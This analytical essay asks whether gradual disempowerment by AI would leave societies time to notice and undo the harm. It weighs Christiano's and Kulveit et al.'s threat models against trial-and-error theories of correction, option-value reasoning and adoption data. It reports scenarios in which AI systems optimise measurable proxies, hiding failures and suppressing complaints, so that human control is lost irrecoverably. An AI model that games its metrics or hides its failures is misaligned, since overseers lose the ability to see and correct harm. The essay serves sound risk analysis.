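# Whether Slow Change Gives Societies Time to Notice and Reverse Harm

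## The argument that slow change can be corrected

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps in which AI replaces people, without a sudden takeover. Most research on catastrophic risk from AI deals with more abrupt scenarios, in which somebody uses a system for cyberattacks or new biological weapons, or a system with goals its makers did not intend seizes control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control without either of these happening. CBS News has since reported, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), that researchers think the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment is now.

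Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well, though nothing guarantees this. One reason they do is that people steer them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need people to work and think for them, which limits how badly they can treat people, even where nobody votes. This need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Even the North Korean government, he said, has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

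AI removes the need for people to do the work. Where machines do a job better than people, a firm that keeps its people loses business to one that replaces them, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the AI systems always follow their instructions. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might in the end fail to secure even their own survival. Some who doubt the stories of an AI takeover share a version of this worry. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, thinks that the poor reliability of AI agents protects against a takeover for now, but worries more that firms will make up for that unreliability by rebuilding human work around the machines.

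In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that gradual disempowerment is slow only compared with the usual takeover scenario and may still take just a few years. He reports that the writer Benjamin Todd, summarising the paper, suggested five to ten years, and that the AI researcher known as Davidad put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away. These are personal guesses, and others, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to spread over decades. But a defence that relies on slowness should also work on the short timetable, and five years is about the length of one parliament.

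### The reply and its premises

The common reply is that a slow process leaves time to fix it. A sudden takeover gives people one chance to prevent it and none afterwards. If influence drains away over years, the early losses will be small, people will see them and object, and anyone who misses one opportunity will get another. Few who make this reply spell out what it assumes, which is at least the following:

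1. The harm becomes visible while it is still small.
2. Enough people then want to stop it.
3. Those people have the means to stop it.
4. They can restore what they lost, or find an acceptable substitute.
5. If one attempt fails, further chances follow.

To correct a harm, people must notice it, agree to respond, act, and restore what they gave up. If a city hands its decisions on housing benefit to an AI system that turns away families who qualify, somebody has to notice the error. Councillors and voters then have to agree that it deserves a response, which is harder if the system also saves money. The city has to end the contract, perhaps while the supplier threatens to sue. It also has to find caseworkers who still know how to judge a claim. If it can't, ending the contract stops the system's wrongful refusals but leaves nobody able to decide who qualifies.

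Noticing harm depends on attention and measurement, reaching agreement depends on politics, and acting depends on power and money. Restoring what was lost depends on whether the old skills and institutions still exist. Evidence that societies are good at one of these is weak evidence that they are good at the others.

The reply depends heavily on the assumption that chances to correct harm recur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correction takes four steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others. A single attempt then succeeds with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The probability that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.76ⁿ, or about 94% for ten attempts. Anyone who accepts all five premises should therefore find the reply persuasive, even if they think societies handle any single attempt badly.

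The calculation also assumes that the odds hold steady and that the attempts are independent. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, ten attempts give about 41%, and an unlimited number of further attempts adds almost nothing. If the same obstacle defeats every attempt, such as a veto that nobody can override, ten chances are worth little more than one. Additional opportunities therefore help much only if they are about as good as the earlier ones.

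The 80,000 Hours profile *Gradual disempowerment* gives as one reason not to worry that advanced AI, if it is otherwise safe, may help people deal with the problem by default. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. An AI adviser that forecasts well and acts in its user's interests could warn citizens early that a policy will reduce their influence and help them organise, making it easier both to notice harm and to agree on a response. But Duvenaud cautions that people with excellent advice may still fail to coordinate, and that governments may not let citizens have AI that is good at organising protest against the government. In that case, the most useful advisers would belong to those who least need help correcting harm. He thinks it is quite unclear whether better advice or stronger competitive pressure will have the greater effect.

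### Heeded warnings and false predictions

The reply rests on a general belief that people act when they can see trouble coming. The philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016) argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that forecasters tend to underestimate how much people will do to avert a bad outcome. The name "sleepwalk bias" comes from their assumption that everyone will sleepwalk into the disaster. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to head off a bloody revolution. Later forecasters expected resources to run out, or expected computers to fail en masse because their date fields could not handle the year 2000. Schubert thinks that in most such cases catastrophe was possible and determined effort prevented it.

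Schubert offers two causes. The first is that extending a trend line is easier than working out how people will respond to the trend. The second is that people don't clearly separate predictions from warnings. A warning is a claim about what will happen unless somebody acts, but listeners often mistake it for a prediction.

That confusion explains why a warning looks like a mistake after people heed it. In another invented case, an engineer warns that a dam has a 90% chance of failing if the owners leave it alone. There is an 80% chance that they repair it, and repair cuts the risk to 5%. The overall chance of failure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22%. Most likely the dam stands, and people remember the engineer as an alarmist, although the warning was correct and may be the reason the dam is still there. People can't tell from the outcome alone whether the dam was sound all along. They would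 need to know the condition of the concrete before the repair, or what happened to similar dams whose owners did nothing.

Schubert suggests that an unconditional prediction of disaster may move people more than a warning of what will happen if nobody acts, because listeners assume that somebody will. Forecasters would then have a reason to sound more certain than they are. If people responded and averted the disaster, the forecasters would look more wrong than if they had given a conditional warning.

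Schubert claims only that sleepwalk bias is one consideration, which others may outweigh. Schubert accepts that sleepwalking does occur, and that it is more likely when people cannot observe a danger in time or cannot act once they have identified it. Schubert guesses that most people distinguish too little between these situations and ones where a response is likely. Sleepwalk bias therefore gives some reason to discount gloomy forecasts about AI in general, but it doesn't show which kind of situation gradual disempowerment is.

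The cartoonist Scott Adams made a much stronger claim. Under Adams's "Law of Slow Moving Disasters", which a reader quoted in the discussion of Schubert's essay, people find a way out "whenever humanity can see a slow-moving disaster coming". Schubert answered by keeping the two claims apart: Adams was saying how things turn out once everything is counted, and Schubert was describing a lean in people's forecasts. The weaker claim can be true while the stronger is false. If forecasters expected fifty disasters out of a hundred foreseen dangers and twenty occurred, they would have been too pessimistic, and there would still have been twenty disasters. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

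Adams's examples are also uneven, as other readers in the same discussion noticed. Malthus made only a conditional claim, that population would outrun food if nothing checked it. The world did escape nuclear war, but the Soviet Union's peaceful collapse surprised almost everyone and is hard to credit to foresight. Adams pointed to a shrinking deficit in the case of the American debt, but the debt itself kept growing. Others proposed counterexamples, such as the ruin of major fisheries, or the summer of 1914, when the crisis ran for more than a month and the diplomats expected to settle it did not. One reader remarked that a proper test would need a representative sample of past warnings, which is difficult to assemble. Nobody in the discussion had one, and a list of famous alarms is a poor substitute because some of them never concerned a real danger.

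Even if societies have a good record of correcting slow harm, that record might not apply to one that doesn't need its people. Every society in the record, including the most brutal, depended on its own people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs.

### A failure that nobody can date

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily," because trouble in one institution spreads to the others. For instance, citizens might turn to the state to protect their place in the economy, but firms that profit from replacing them will be using some of that profit to influence the state and public opinion.

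Six years earlier, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar process in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Trial and error works well on the first kind, and machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise reported satisfaction than to help somebody live well. A police force that optimises hard enough for fewer reported crimes will end up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. This challenges the premise that harm becomes visible while it is small, because the system has learned to improve the same statistics that people would use to find the harm.

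Christiano agrees with the optimists that correction works at first, as people recognise these problems, choose better measures and impose restrictions where they find abuse. He argues that it stops working when the system becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning, because people then automate the repairs as well, and the automated repairs optimise for measurable targets of their own.

In Christiano's scenario, there may never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". Much of the public has a vague sense that something is wrong and supports reforms that miss the real problem. Educated people disagree, and reasonably so, because people really are getting richer and the trouble looks like corporate lobbying, which societies have lived with for a long time. Some states do slow the change sharply, but they fall behind the others economically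 and militarily.

The early stages may not seem even slightly harmful. In the scenario that 80,000 Hours sketches, the first adopters of AI succeed. A financial firm beats its human competitors, a politician wins elections with the help of AI advisers, and rivals copy them. Signs of drift appear later, when a company's share price may fall if its board overrules the AI's advice.

Christiano adds that people may not agree to expensive precautions without a warning shot, meaning a failure large enough to alarm them and small enough to survive. Yet if they handle small failures well, medium-sized ones may never happen, and nothing will prompt a response to the largest. Sceptics can also cite each small failure that people prevent as a false alarm, as with the engineer's dam.

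Christiano offers a scenario, not evidence that events will go this way, and he says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be improbable. His scenario also assumes that developers have failed to build AI that tries to do what its operators want, whereas Kulveit and colleagues believe that disempowerment could follow even if developers succeed. The lack of a moment of general recognition weakens the reply less than it may seem to, because legislatures act on majorities and regulators often act on less. The reply needs only enough people to agree while they can still do something, though on Christiano's account even that may be impossible.

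### Slow, visible and reversible

A change can be slow without being visible or reversible, though people on both sides tend to conflate the three properties. A change is slow if it advances little in the time people need to respond to it. It is visible if they can detect it and tell what is causing it. It is reversible if they can undo it with the money and effort they are willing to spend. High blood pressure usually develops slowly and responds to treatment, but the patient feels nothing and may learn of it only from a measurement. Pumping ancient groundwater also depletes it slowly, and anyone who measures the wells can see the level fall, but rain will not refill some of these aquifers soon enough to help the farmers above them.

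Delegation to AI could resemble the groundwater case. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people handing their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. The handover could happen openly, but people would have built a collective far more powerful than themselves. Eventually they could not reverse the change, because nearly everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would not want them to.

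Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution as a historical comparison. Its members owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs. They could see what was happening, but most of the new wealth still went to others. The comparison shows that a powerful group can watch its own decline without stopping it. It is a weaker example of harm, because the country as a whole became far richer and many people outside the landed families would not have wanted to reverse the change.

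With AI, the last chance to reverse course may come well before the damage is obvious. Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment when humanity has no plausible way out from the moment when people die. Davidad, who expects robotics to delay the physical side of the process, put the irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty years away, a gap of at least five years. Duvenaud thinks people could live comfortably for a long time after losing their influence, with cheap goods and excellent services, while the machine economy keeps growing. They would have ample time to notice their position but no means of changing it.

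## How trial and error corrects mistakes, and what it requires

The belief that people can repair a gradual harm as they go along draws on an older argument about how to govern. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper contrasted two kinds of reformer. The utopian plans an ideal society and rebuilds everything to fit it. The piecemeal engineer picks one evil that people suffer from now, alters one institution, and compares the result with the expected one. Popper preferred piecemeal engineering because he thought reformers couldn't prove a policy right in advance and could only find out where it was wrong. If they change everything at once, they can't tell which change did the damage.

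Officials seldom start with a grand plan. In *The science of "muddling" through*, the political scientist Lindblom (1959) imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. In theory, the administrator would list every value at stake, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy against the list. Nobody has the time or the knowledge to do this. Lindblom observed that officials instead make policy in small steps, an approach called incrementalism. They compare a few options close to existing policy, choose one, watch what happens and adjust the next step accordingly.

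Comparing only a few options means ignoring many consequences. *Assessing incrementalism* recounts Lindblom's answer that every important interest has a watchdog. If officials overlook farmers, the farmers' lobby complains, and the next version of the policy takes account of them. Nobody has to aim at the common good, or even know that they are correcting an error. But the people who get hurt do need leverage, meaning they can make others respond because those others need their labour, taxes, votes, purchases or consent. Gradual disempowerment would weaken the watchdogs by reducing this leverage.

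Critics complained that small steps could produce only small changes. Lindblom replied in a sequel, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), that a rapid series of small steps can change a society more than an occasional large reform. Such a series can also take a society a long way in a bad direction through steps that each looked acceptable, because comparing today's policy with a slight variation on it reveals little about how far the last fifty changes have moved the society.

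### The cost of forbidding trials

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for trial and error against people who want proof of safety first. Days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) wrote in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, that he did not think the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He made the full argument nine years later in *Searching for Safety*, which divides the management of risk into "trial and error, and trial without error".

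Under trial without error, nobody may try something until they have shown that it will do no harm. But people mostly discover what harm something does by trying it, so the rule forbids the trials that could show it is safe. Fewer trials also mean fewer mistakes to learn from, and the errors in current practice stay uncorrected. When regulators hold back a drug, they prevent any injuries it would cause, but the patients it would have helped stay ill. Suppressing a danger in one place may also shift it to people who have no practice in handling it.

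Wildavsky therefore usually preferred resilience (recovering from whatever goes wrong) to anticipation (trying to prevent it). A review from the Cato Institute praised his chapters on how the human body overcomes infections and how ecosystems recover from disruption. These examples are less reassuring than they seem, because infections killed many individuals while the species developed its defences, and a burnt forest recovers partly because seeds blow in from unburnt ones. If the whole world economy came to depend on AI in a way that people regretted, no unaffected economy would be left to help restore it.

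Wildavsky made an exception for large-scale harm, agreeing that society should sometimes try to prevent it. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had earlier considered a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe. They wrote that its members would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Wildavsky and more cautious writers disagree mostly about how often such situations arise.

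### Four conditions

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988), who had both worked for Lindblom at Yale, asked why the United States had suffered no disaster from its riskier civilian technologies despite decades of warnings. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, gene splicing, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They expected to find that regulators had handled these risks badly, but found "a surprisingly intelligent process".

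Their history of pesticides contains a nearly perfect case of correction. Soon after American farmers began spraying in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were suffering. Orchardists doubted that spraying was the cause, so entomologists put a net over a tree with bees inside and gave it the normal spray, which killed a large share of them. By the 1890s advisers were telling farmers to spray only after the blossom, and the orchardists, who needed bees to pollinate their trees, quickly complied. The losses were bearable and appeared fast, a simple experiment was enough to establish the cause, and the remedy was to spray a little later in the year.

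Arsenic in the soil was a harder case. Farmers first saw bigger crops after spraying, and they kept spraying despite repeated warnings. By the 1920s the soil in some orchards held more than forty times the natural concentration of arsenic, and newly planted trees were hard to keep alive. Persuasive evidence of harm from DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate. Morone and Woodhouse nevertheless judge that such delays slowed learning but did not prevent it, and that most Americans in the 1980s were safer from pesticides than their parents or grandparents had been.

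They conclude that trial and error works well if people can bear the effects of errors and receive intelligible feedback fairly promptly. Feedback can be prompt without being intelligible. If a police department puts more officers in the subway and crime falls, the officers may deserve the credit, or the economy may, or the weather. The British historian of science David Collingridge added the cost of repair. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he called a decision easy to correct if people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply, and can then remove its effects at little expense. Together, these defenders of trial and error ask for four things:

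1. Each error does only as much damage as people can bear.
2. The damage shows soon.
3. People can trace the damage to its cause.
4. They can undo it cheaply.

New technologies rarely meet all four, and Collingridge is best known for explaining why. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time those effects were clear, too much else depended on the car to change it easily. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. Early on, people know too little about a technology's harms to justify restricting it, and by the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". The extreme case is lock-in, where no single party is willing to bear the burden of abandoning an earlier choice.

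Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he advised choosing technologies that remain easy to change. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that this favours many small units over a few very large ones, and low fixed costs over heavy investment in specialised infrastructure, even if society loses some economies of scale. A few companies running enormous data centres are close to the opposite of what he recommended.

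Collingridge also described how prompt feedback can mislead. Energy planners who expect demand to rise build more power stations. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, and the forecast comes true. The planners never find out whether a smaller system would have served just as well. Collingridge called this a "hedging circle". A firm that reorganises its work around AI because it expects to depend on AI could likewise see its forecast come true without learning whether it would have done just as well with less AI.

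Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that nobody can decide how much to spend on keeping a technology easy to change without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If air pollution was unforeseeable in 1908, so was the cost of monitoring it. Croy thinks Collingridge exaggerated people's ignorance. The consequences of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car had been in 1908. Developers should therefore use what foresight they have and make sure some of the options they pursue are easy to correct. This is sensible advice for AI too, since researchers have described gradual disempowerment in some detail before it has happened, though they can't say how likely it is.

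Morone and Woodhouse recommend creating the conditions for trial and error where they do not exist. Their best example is gene splicing. In the mid-1970s biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape from laboratories and start epidemics. The US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest, including the use of organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers then tested the worst cases they could think of. As reassuring results came in, the institutes relaxed the rules step by step.

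This sequence is hard to copy. Morone and Woodhouse admit that gene splicing was the easiest of their five problems, because researchers could both contain the hazard and test it. They could do neither properly with the ozone layer or the climate. Morone and Woodhouse also limited their study to physical threats to health and the environment, and expressly set aside other worries, such as unemployment caused by industrial robots. Their encouraging record therefore contains no case of people losing influence over their institutions.

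### What the ability to turn back is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice has an easily overlooked drawback, which is that it removes the chance to act on anything people learn later. Economists call the value of that chance "option value".

Suppose a country can adopt an AI system now or wait a year. Adopting now yields 10 in the first year. After that, there is a 0.6 probability that the system turns out well and yields another 30, and a 0.4 probability that it turns out badly and causes a loss of 40.

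- If the country cannot undo a bad outcome, adopting now is worth 10 + 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 40 = 12.
- If the country can undo it and so avoid the loss, adopting now is worth 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 28.
- If the country waits, and learns in the meantime how the system will turn out, it gives up the first 10 and adopts only in the good case. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

So waiting is better than adopting irreversibly and worse than adopting reversibly. If undoing works with probability *r*, adopting is worth 12 + 16*r*, which is more than 18 once *r* exceeds 0.375. At the 24% chance of success from the earlier four-step example, the country should wait. Two independent attempts would raise the chance to about 42%, enough to favour adopting if little damage occurs between the attempts.

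The threshold rises with the size of the possible loss. If a bad outcome meant a loss of 400 instead of 40, *r* would have to exceed about 0.94. A society that often fails to correct its mistakes can still reasonably experiment when the possible loss is modest, but correction must be nearly certain before it risks a very large loss.

All of this assumes that the country learns something by waiting. If it learns nothing during the year, it faces the same gamble at the end and has lost the first 10. Waiting is then worth only 18 − 16 = 2, and adopting is better even if it is irreversible. More generally, if waiting reveals the answer with probability *q*, it is worth 2 + 16*q*, and adopting is better whenever *r* exceeds *q* − 0.625. If *q* is below 0.625, the country should adopt even if it can never go back.

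Wildavsky and his critics disagree mainly about *q*. Wildavsky thought people learn about dangers chiefly by running into them, which would make *q* low and delay mostly a waste of time. Advocates of caution put *q* higher because they expect to learn a good deal from research, small trials and the experience of countries that adopt earlier. Even with a low *q*, Wildavsky's conclusion holds only for bearable losses. If a bad outcome costs 400 and is irreversible, the gamble has a negative expected value in either year, and the country should decline it even if waiting teaches nothing.

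Formal models of AI adoption differ on the same point. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that if people discover harms through real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. The argument for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assumed instead that society learns about the risks over time, and that some sectors may be unable to give the technology up if it proves dangerous. In their model, the best path of adoption is gradual and typically convex, meaning slow at first and faster later. They call one of their results paradoxical. If the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, society should adopt the technology more slowly the faster it improves, because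 each gain in productivity also makes a disaster worse. Firms that don't bear all the damage will not follow the best path on their own. A single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society if the technology turns out well or lose less if it turns out badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an "adaptive speed limit", which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and is revised by the regulator as evidence arrives. Going slowly now preserves the option of stopping later. Wider use cannot fully replace waiting, because some side effects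 become visible only after enough time has passed.

These results support neither a general ban nor a policy of releasing first and repairing later. They also depend on a regulator who can enforce the cap in every period, including the late ones. That is a strong assumption if the technology gradually weakens governments' control over the firms they regulate.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, officially uses a form of trial and error as its approach to safety. It calls this iterative deployment: it releases increasingly capable systems, learns from how people use them and applies the lessons to the next system. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single discontinuous moment, so it treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld its language model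 GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a continuous series of ever more useful systems, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" and society has time to adapt.

OpenAI warns, however, that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. It says that if a model's risks ever outweigh its benefits, it may restrict the model to trusted users or constrained environments, or release tools that the AI developed instead of the AI itself. These measures would count as containment in Morone and Woodhouse's terms.

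OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent case in which trial and error worked well. The company gave some of its staff a model that could work on a task for a long time, and the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, designed new tests around the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The case supports Wildavsky's argument, since the failures appeared only in use. It also came close to meeting all four conditions, because the company kept the trial small, found the failures during use, could inspect what the model had done, and could switch it off.

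Gradual disempowerment would meet few of these conditions. A single release may do little damage, but the trial continues as customers rearrange their work around the product. The damage may also grow. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay on risk, notes that when the parts of a complex system are closely coupled, failures can become more likely and more serious in unknown ways. For example, a bank, its suppliers and its regulator might all come to rely on similar models and so miss the same problems.

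The evidence would also arrive late and be hard to interpret. Engineers can find a model's misbehaviour in a log, but a decline in citizens' influence over their government might take years to show in any statistic. By then, several companies would have released several generations of models. As with the police in the subway, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of AI from everything else that had changed.

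Undoing the damage is harder still. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Withdrawing a model also doesn't bring back the staff a customer dismissed, although some firms and governments have rehired people. OpenAI lists "societal disruption" among the failures it worries about, and says that societies will have to find democratic ways to decide on the trade-offs. That leaves most of the correcting to institutions that can't inspect the models as closely or pause them as quickly as OpenAI can.

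People also disagree about whether developers should have to prove a technology safe or objectors should have to prove it dangerous. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's safety page tips it towards releasing a model unless somebody has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Morone and Woodhouse treat the burden of proof as an important part of any cautious strategy, and observed that in American regulation it had moved over several decades towards those who wanted to introduce a technology. If Brundage is right, OpenAI's approach moves the burden back towards those who object. Nobody could produce evidence of immediate danger for a harm that builds up over years, so under that standard releases would continue while the harm grew.

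## How fast AI spreads and how fast institutions respond

Whether a change is gradual depends on how quickly people can respond to it. The response lag is the time between the first credible sign of a harm and when a remedy takes effect. If a quantity doubles every *T* months and the response lag is *L* months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) during the lag.

If institutions take two years to respond, a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of about 100 in that time, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by a factor of about 2.3. Halving the lag reduces the growth factor to its square root, so with a one-year response the faster quantity would grow about 10 times. To respond before a quantity quadruples, institutions have two doubling times, which is about 7 months in the fast case and 40 in the slow one.

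In 2026, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, while the number of people who use OpenAI's products has recently been doubling about every 20 months. Whether AI is spreading gradually therefore depends on the measure. A hundredfold rise in a capability does not imply a hundredfold rise in harm. The formula also assumes steady growth, but a share of a population cannot keep growing at the same rate for long.

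### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes its main measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve to each model's results. The curve estimates the model's chance of success as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the time the task takes a person and *k* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, the value of *t* at which the model's estimated chance of success is one half. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model takes, since the model usually works several times faster than a person.

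The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The doubling time is the more reliable of these figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the response-lag formula magnifies small errors in the doubling time. Growth over two years is about 170 times if the doubling time is 10% shorter than 3.6 months, and about 67 times if it is 10% longer.

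The same proportional increase in task length can add a little difficulty for AI or a lot, depending on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

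METR warns against reading the time horizon as a measure of how many jobs AI could take over. Its tasks are mainly software tasks with clear criteria for success, and the people it times have as little background knowledge as a new employee. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

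In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their own companies. Based on benchmark scores, Naam estimated that the best models of early September should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take 26.7 hours. OpenAI's own central estimate for real work was about 12 minutes, so the benchmark figure was 133 times as long. Naam also found that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has not published similar data.

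### How much people use it

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in total. A year earlier, Tech.eu reported over 800 million for ChatGPT alone in *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025). If the two counts are comparable, the number is doubling about every 20 months. Between 2023 and 2025 it rose eightfold in about two years, doubling about every eight months, so growth has already slowed considerably.

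Surveys of working time are more informative than counts of users, because a user may open a chatbot once a week or all day. The best American series is Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. In August 2026, 60.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for some purpose, and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs. Workers spent only 5.3% of all working hours using it, and the researchers estimate that it saved 2.1% of all working hours.

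These figures don't rise steadily. The same survey found that in May, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for 6.3% of working hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). The drop by August may be noise or a summer effect, but it left the share of workers no higher than the previous November's 40.7%. A separate study with the polling company Gallup found that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

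Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". AI is used in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. The evidence on firms is less consistent. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product by September. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a payments company whose customers may not be typical. US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They find small effects on employment and productivity so far, and some signs of an effect on people early in their careers. They expect most of the transition to come later.

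| Measure | Recent change | Doubling time | Growth in 24 months at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks AI completes half the time | METR's trend | 3.6 months | about 100 times |
| Weekly users of OpenAI's products | over 800 million to 1.2 billion in a year | about 20 months | about 2.3 times |
| US adults under 65 who use generative AI | 40% to 60.8% in two years | about 40 months | about 1.5 times |
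| US working hours that involve generative AI | between 0.5% and 3.5% to 5.3% in two years | 7 to 40 months | 1.5 to 11 times |
| Decisions that people delegate to AI | no comparable series | unknown | unknown |

The last row matters most for gradual disempowerment, and hours of use are a poor substitute for it. Suppose an AI system decides 900 of the 1,000 claims that a hypothetical benefits office receives each week, without human involvement. The caseworkers spend all their time on the other 100 and never open the system. A survey of their hours would record no AI use, although AI makes 90% of the decisions. A lawyer who polishes letters with a chatbot all day would count as a heavy user but might delegate nothing important.

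An office that delegates claims to an AI system has not lost influence over its decisions if it can still find the system's errors, overrule them and take the claims back. But employees who know that a machine could replace them next year may bargain less hard today, and so lose influence before anyone delegates their work. Adoption surveys would not detect that loss.

### Why organisations slow AI down

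In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow change on the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. They distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns methods into products. They also distinguish adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use a product, from diffusion, the wider social process by which use spreads. Because each of the four has its own speed limits, they expect decades of gradual change even if methods advance suddenly.

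Safety concerns are one reason AI spreads slowly in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 such uses of machine learning and found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Complex models can fail in ways that developers miss. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was relying partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

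Organisations also slow the spread of AI. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little to raise factory productivity. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar changes. Much of the knowledge firms would need is unwritten, and each firm has to learn it separately.

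Some of the evidence in "AI as Normal Technology" is now out of date. The paper cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Both figures are now higher. The paper also suggested that people might be adopting generative AI more slowly than they had adopted personal computers. Harvard University researchers now find that it reached similar levels of use at work in a third of the time, though this doesn't address the objection that many people use it lightly. The paper's most outdated claim is that AI has had a modest effect on real software engineering. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reported.

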